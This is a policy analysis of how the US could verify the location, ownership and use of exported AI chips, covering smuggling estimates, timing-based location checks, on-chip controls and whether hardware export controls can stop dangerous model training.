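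A training cluster has to last for months rather than years. Meta reported that during a 54-day stretch of training Llama 3 in 2024 on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions and faulty GPU memory caused 72. Even if every fault had required a new GPU, Meta would have replaced about 1.3 percent of the GPUs. A French developer that kept a few percent extra chips as spares could finish a 100-day run without buying more.

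Listing the developer also would not stop Americans from buying access to its model, because the Entity List restricts what people send to a company, not what they buy from it. The main effect would be to make it harder for the developer to get equipment for its next cluster. The developer would have to weigh that loss before starting the run, so a BIS warning at the planning stage might do more than any later penalty. But if BIS waited for proof and then moved as fast as it did against Sophgo, the listing would come at about the time the training finished.

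## What can be verified after a chip has been delivered

BIS can list or fine a company only after it finds out what the company did with its chips. For an installed chip, it would have to learn where the chip is, who owns or rents it, what it is computing, and whether the resulting model is dangerous. The available tools are most useful for locating chips and least useful for assessing models, so they are much better suited to enforcing rules against smuggling than a rule against dangerous training.

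### Where the chip is

BIS's traditional method is the end-use check, in which an officer visits the buyer and looks for the goods. BIS had 11 export control officers abroad, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025), and one of them reportedly covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Its enforcement chief said that BIS sometimes flies agents from the United States to places without an officer, including Brazil (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). BIS completed roughly 1,500 checks in its 2023 fiscal year, but they covered every kind of controlled item, from aircraft parts to laboratory equipment.

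BIS may gain more capacity to check chips after delivery. It has asked Congress for $450 million for fiscal year 2027, up from $235 million, and Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* reports that the request includes 40 export control officers abroad. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, argues that even this would still leave BIS short of the capacity it needs, and suggests that BIS accredit private auditors to do some of the checks.

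Even with more officers, BIS would still need the host government's consent to carry out checks. An October 2022 policy is meant to discourage governments from refusing. If a government holds up a check for 60 days, BIS can start adding the company to the Unverified List, a warning list. If the delay lasts another 60 days, BIS can start adding the company to the Entity List. The threat of being listed gives the company a reason to lobby its government for access.

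An inspection also shows only what was in the building that day. One broker told reporters that a $120 million order was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia's own staff, yet Epoch AI includes the order's 2,400 chips in its tally of diverted chips.

That tally is part of the most detailed public estimate of smuggling, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The research group estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It reached the figure in two ways:

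- **Diversion.** Epoch AI added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted unproven allegations, then scaled the total up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. This gave about 530,000.
- **Resale.** It multiplied the number of dealers in China's gray market by the number of chips each sells, then added an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers. This gave about 700,000.

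The two results agree fairly well, but both depend on guesses. Epoch AI based its detection rate partly on those for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, also make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged diversions. The Megaspeed figure comes from the gap between the at least 136,000 GPUs it reportedly imported and the roughly 86,000 Nvidia counted at its sites. Megaspeed denies diverting chips, and if it is right, the total is much lower.

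Other estimates overlap with this one. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Customs data are a rougher check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Customs offices can record the same shipment differently, so some of the gap may not reflect smuggling.

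The width of these ranges matters less than it seems for a rule on dangerous training. About 29,000 H100s, a tenth of even the lowest estimate, can perform 10^26 operations in 100 days. A regulator mainly needs to know whether one developer has gathered that many chips in one place, and can't learn that from a national total.

### Checking location by the speed of light

A cheaper way to locate a chip is to time its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. Because the signal has to travel both ways, a chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds must be within 750 kilometers of it. A reply from southern China, more than 1,800 kilometers away, would take at least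 12 milliseconds. A slow reply is only weak evidence that a chip is far away, because network congestion can also delay replies from nearby chips.

Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared timing checks with physical inspections and several other methods, including video inspections, satellite positioning and inventory software. They concluded that only timing checks and physical inspections are currently verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. Tavenner (2026) reports in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that they simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks did.

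A smuggler could defeat a timing check by extracting the secret key from a chip in Shenzhen and loading it onto a computer in Kuala Lumpur, which would then answer in the chip's place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware rather than by a key. Their method recognized GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

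Timing checks are also little help before a chip is plugged in, but American authorities have other tools for that stage. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that they hid tracking devices in shipments they considered likely to end up in China.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require some kind of location check. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows facility inspections, company attestations or timing signals. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism. Rehman objects that the text allows "periodic" inspections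 without requiring surprise ones, so a smuggler could move servers back before the auditors came.

In early December the bill seemed close to passing. It was one of three chip bills that lawmakers were considering adding to the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach three export-control bills.

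The chip industry disputes that location checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes Nvidia software that comes close to such a check. The software, Fleet Intelligence, was announced in December 2025. It lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in, but customers can choose not to use it.

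A timing check would suit extraterritorial control because the United States could place the duty on Nvidia in California, and no American officer would have to enter a foreign building. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, says companies would keep the location data and notify the government only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Foreign buyers may not find that reassuring. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chips could be tracked and shut down remotely; Nvidia denied that they could.

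Both hypothetical cases would pass a location check, because the Malaysian operator's chips are in Malaysia and the French developer's are in France. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a similar point about a GPU in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or be part of a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

### Who owns or rents it

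Cloud companies often ask customers for little more than a name and a payment method. Stricter checks, modeled on those that banks make, cover the customer's owners, key staff and stated purpose. Avellar recommends using software to search company filings for links to restricted parties, and checking whether customers' business records fit their stated plans. These checks work best before a sale, and they do not show what happens afterward, such as a Chinese company buying the customer a year later.

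In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report foreigners who trained large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. BIS took comments until that April but does not appear to have issued a final rule. The reporting requirement was based on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked. BIS could perhaps still adopt the identity checks, because they were based on an order Trump signed in January 2021.

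Even a final rule would not have covered the operator in the Malaysian case, because it owns its servers and does not resell anyone's service. The due diligence duty in the remote access rule does apply to that operator.

Suppose a company in Singapore asks the operator for 1,000 H100s. Singapore's register lists the company's only shareholder as a company in the British Virgin Islands, where shareholders' names are not generally public. That second company might belong to a Chinese developer, a nominee acting for one, or a wealthy family with no connection to China. The operator can demand a signed statement of ownership, but a customer willing to set up this structure may also be willing to lie in the statement.

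The operator might learn more from the customer's behavior, such as payments from a bank in Hangzhou or engineers logging in from there. An operator that notices these signs and does nothing takes a legal risk, because BIS could treat them as evidence of "knowledge".

Ownership can also be hard to classify even when it is public. A company owned in equal thirds by three unrelated Chinese investors might have no "ultimate parent". The suspended Affiliates Rule addressed a similar problem by adding together the stakes of listed owners, but the remote access rule depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters.

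The case of Megaspeed, an importer of $4.6 billion in chips, shows how long tracing ownership can take. American officials began looking into the company about two years before *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research nonprofit C4ADS, used company records to investigate its ownership. A small operator in Kuala Lumpur has a few days and a compliance officer to trace a customer's ownership.

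BIS could make tracing easier by keeping its own record of who has the chips. CNAS (2025) recommends that companies notify BIS whenever they export, reexport or transfer ownership of a controlled AI chip. BIS would then have something like the list of importers that Malaysia's trade minister asked Washington for. The record would not cover customers who rent the chips, because renting does not change who owns them.

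### What the chip is computing

Under the remote access rule, an operator has to add up how much computing power its Chinese customers can use. What they use it for matters only if they claim the exemption for recommender systems. A rule on dangerous training would require checking how the computing power is used.

An operator can tell from its billing records, without reading a customer's code, how many chips the customer used, for how long, and how they were connected. In the Malaysian case, 3,250 H100s running for 90 days can perform at most 2.5 × 10^25 operations at 16-bit precision, or twice that at 8 bits. The records can therefore show that a customer had enough computing capacity to cross a threshold, but not that it used all of that capacity to train one model.

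Network traffic can also help distinguish training a model from serving users. In a typical training run, thousands of chips work through a batch of data, exchange results and start again, so traffic between servers is heavy and regular. Little crosses the internet until the developer downloads the weights. When a company serves users, requests arrive over the internet at all hours, usually with a daily peak, and small groups of chips answer them separately.

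Ansari reports that software trained to recognize such patterns identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. Even at that accuracy, most of the customers it flags could be false positives. If ten of an operator's 1,000 customers were training large models, and the software was right 95 percent of the time about both groups, it would flag nine or ten of those customers and about 50 who were not training large models. Researchers have not systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work.

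Newer training methods make the patterns less distinct. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model attempt many problems, scores the attempts and adjusts the weights to make successful ones more likely. Much of the computation goes into running the model, so the cluster can look as if it is serving users. A cluster can also look this way when a developer uses one model to write training data for another. Caputo warned in 2025 that gains in ability were coming less from the large pretraining runs that regulators had learned to look for.

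An observer outside the building can verify much less. Infrared images can reveal an undeclared data center by its heat, and a power company knows how much electricity the site uses. But the 3,250 H100s draw only about 4 megawatts, which would be easy to miss in a 100-megawatt facility. Other work, such as a climate simulation, also uses a lot of power for weeks. Ansari found no published study of how often other work is mistaken for AI training in power monitoring.

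Published training code can reveal which chips a developer used. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) examines code that the Chinese company Tencent had published. The code used a communications library that works only on Nvidia GPUs, a number format that Nvidia's older GPUs do not support, and a fast connection that Nvidia reserves for its data-center chips. These features left only a few possible GPU models. The method shows what kind of chip a developer used, but not how many it had or who owned them, and it works only if developers publish their code.

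Several proposals would have the hardware keep a record. The table gives Ansari's April 2026 ratings of their readiness, alongside methods that already exist.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Chips and hours per customer | Usable now | Miss developers that own their chips |
| Workload recognition | Whether a job looks like training | Usable now if customers cooperate | Untested against disguise |
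| Power monitoring | That a large cluster is running | Usable now, roughly | Can't separate AI from other heavy computing |
| Counters on the chip | Operations performed | Needs research | No working prototype built for regulators |
| Secure enclaves | That a chip ran the code its user declared | Needs research | Do not yet cover large clusters |
| Training transcripts | That a declared run produced a given model | Needs research | Miss undeclared runs |

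The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia built them for finding faults, and someone with control of the chip's firmware may be able to tamper with them. One proposed design would scatter thousands of tiny security circuits across a chip, and each would disable part of the chip when a licensed allowance of computation ran out. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. Another design would put a separate guard processor in a sealed case to monitor everything going in and out of the chip.

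A secure enclave is a protected mode in which a chip encrypts its work and can issue a signed report of what it ran. A developer could use the report to show a regulator that it stayed under a limit, without revealing the model. But the enclave also hides the work from the data center's owner, so a customer that uses one and shares no report is harder to monitor.

To make a training transcript, the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals and records which data it used between them. An inspector then repeats a few randomly chosen stretches of training and checks that the results match. This could catch a developer that misdescribed a run, but not one that did a second run on undeclared chips.

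Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If the companies began in early 2027, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and 2035. Until then, the French developer could keep training on its existing GPUs.

In the French case, there is also no cloud company to report on its customer, because the developer owns and runs the data center. France could send inspectors to read the logs, but BIS would have little information beyond the data center's electricity use and whatever the developer chose to publish.

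### Whether the model is dangerous

Even a complete record of the training would not show whether the French developer's model could help someone make a pathogen. That would require testing the model itself, because two developers can use the same chips for the same number of days and get models with very different abilities if they choose different data and methods.

To test a model reliably, testers need enough access to remove its safeguards, because someone who stole or downloaded the weights could do the same. The testers may also need to train the model further on the subject they are worried about. No chip rule gives BIS the right to test a model in France this way. The EAR lets BIS demand records about controlled items, but weights trained abroad are probably no longer controlled. The EU's AI Office can evaluate a model once the developer puts it on the EU market, and Britain's AI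 Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers.

This is one reason many proposals use computing power as a stand-in for danger. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, call it a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy". They add that tests can miss dangers nobody thought to look for, whereas a limit on computation applies before the model exists. That is an advantage, but the limit has to change as methods improve. They suggest lowering it whenever a model reaches a given level of ability with less computation than earlier models needed.

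An American regulator could do some of that calibration at home by testing American models and recording how much computation each took to train. It could then estimate what a French developer might achieve with a cluster of a given size. The estimate would be too low if the French developer had better methods, and a secretive developer would have no reason to reveal them.

Some ways of building a capable model leave very little for an outsider to see. With distillation, much of the relevant computation has already happened in the original developer's data center. Further training of a published model is even less visible. A developer could perform 10^23 operations, a lot for that purpose, in about 46 days on 64 H100s, with the servers drawing less than 100 kilowatts.

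Developers can also spread one run across many sites, so that no single operator sees all of it. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^22 operations, or about 1/170 of the EU's threshold. Distributed training is therefore not yet a proven way to hide a frontier run, although the methods are advancing quickly.

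### Whether hardware controls are futile

Gupta and colleagues concluded from problems like these that controls on hardware were failing. Their main example was Hunyuan-Large, a language model that Tencent released in November 2024 and said it had trained on Nvidia's H20. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market and kept its TPP below the limits of the time, at about 15 percent of the H100's. Tencent compensated for the lower performance with efficient software and a design that uses only part of the model for each token. The H20 also has more memory than the common version of the H100, which makes it easier to train large models. They added that Chinese companies were still getting restricted chips by stockpiling, smuggling and renting.

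Hunyuan-Large is better evidence against a particular threshold than against chip controls in general, because Tencent could legally buy H20s, which did not require a US export license until April 2025. The broader point about software still holds, because better methods let developers do more with the chips they have. But those methods help American developers too, so a developer with more chips can still be ahead.

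Defenders of the controls reply that the controls only have to make training slower and more expensive. Avellar applies the same standard to verification, which can be worthwhile even if smugglers can evade it, as long as evading it raises their costs.

There is decent evidence that the controls make computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that its companies use remotely. That is about an eighth of the world's total, although China has some of the leading AI developers. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the normal price. Its *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years, partly because the software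 for Chinese chips is unreliable. The Institute for Security and Technology found that H200 sales help Chinese companies make up for a shortage of computing power, which suggests that the shortage is real.

At an illustrative price of $25,000 each, 29,000 H100s cost $725 million. Smugglers charging 1.5 to 2 times that price would add about $360 million to $725 million. That would stop a startup, but probably not a large technology company or a government. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power, so enforcement has left a large gap.

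The reply is persuasive if the aim is to keep a rival behind. Delay can also help with safety if governments use the time well. They could test the leading models to learn what developers with fewer chips will probably be able to build a year or so later, and prepare by improving vaccines or screening orders for synthetic DNA. This works only if the dangerous model resembles one that somebody has already tested. A small model trained mainly on pathogen data might not, and its developer would need so few chips that the controls would barely slow it down.
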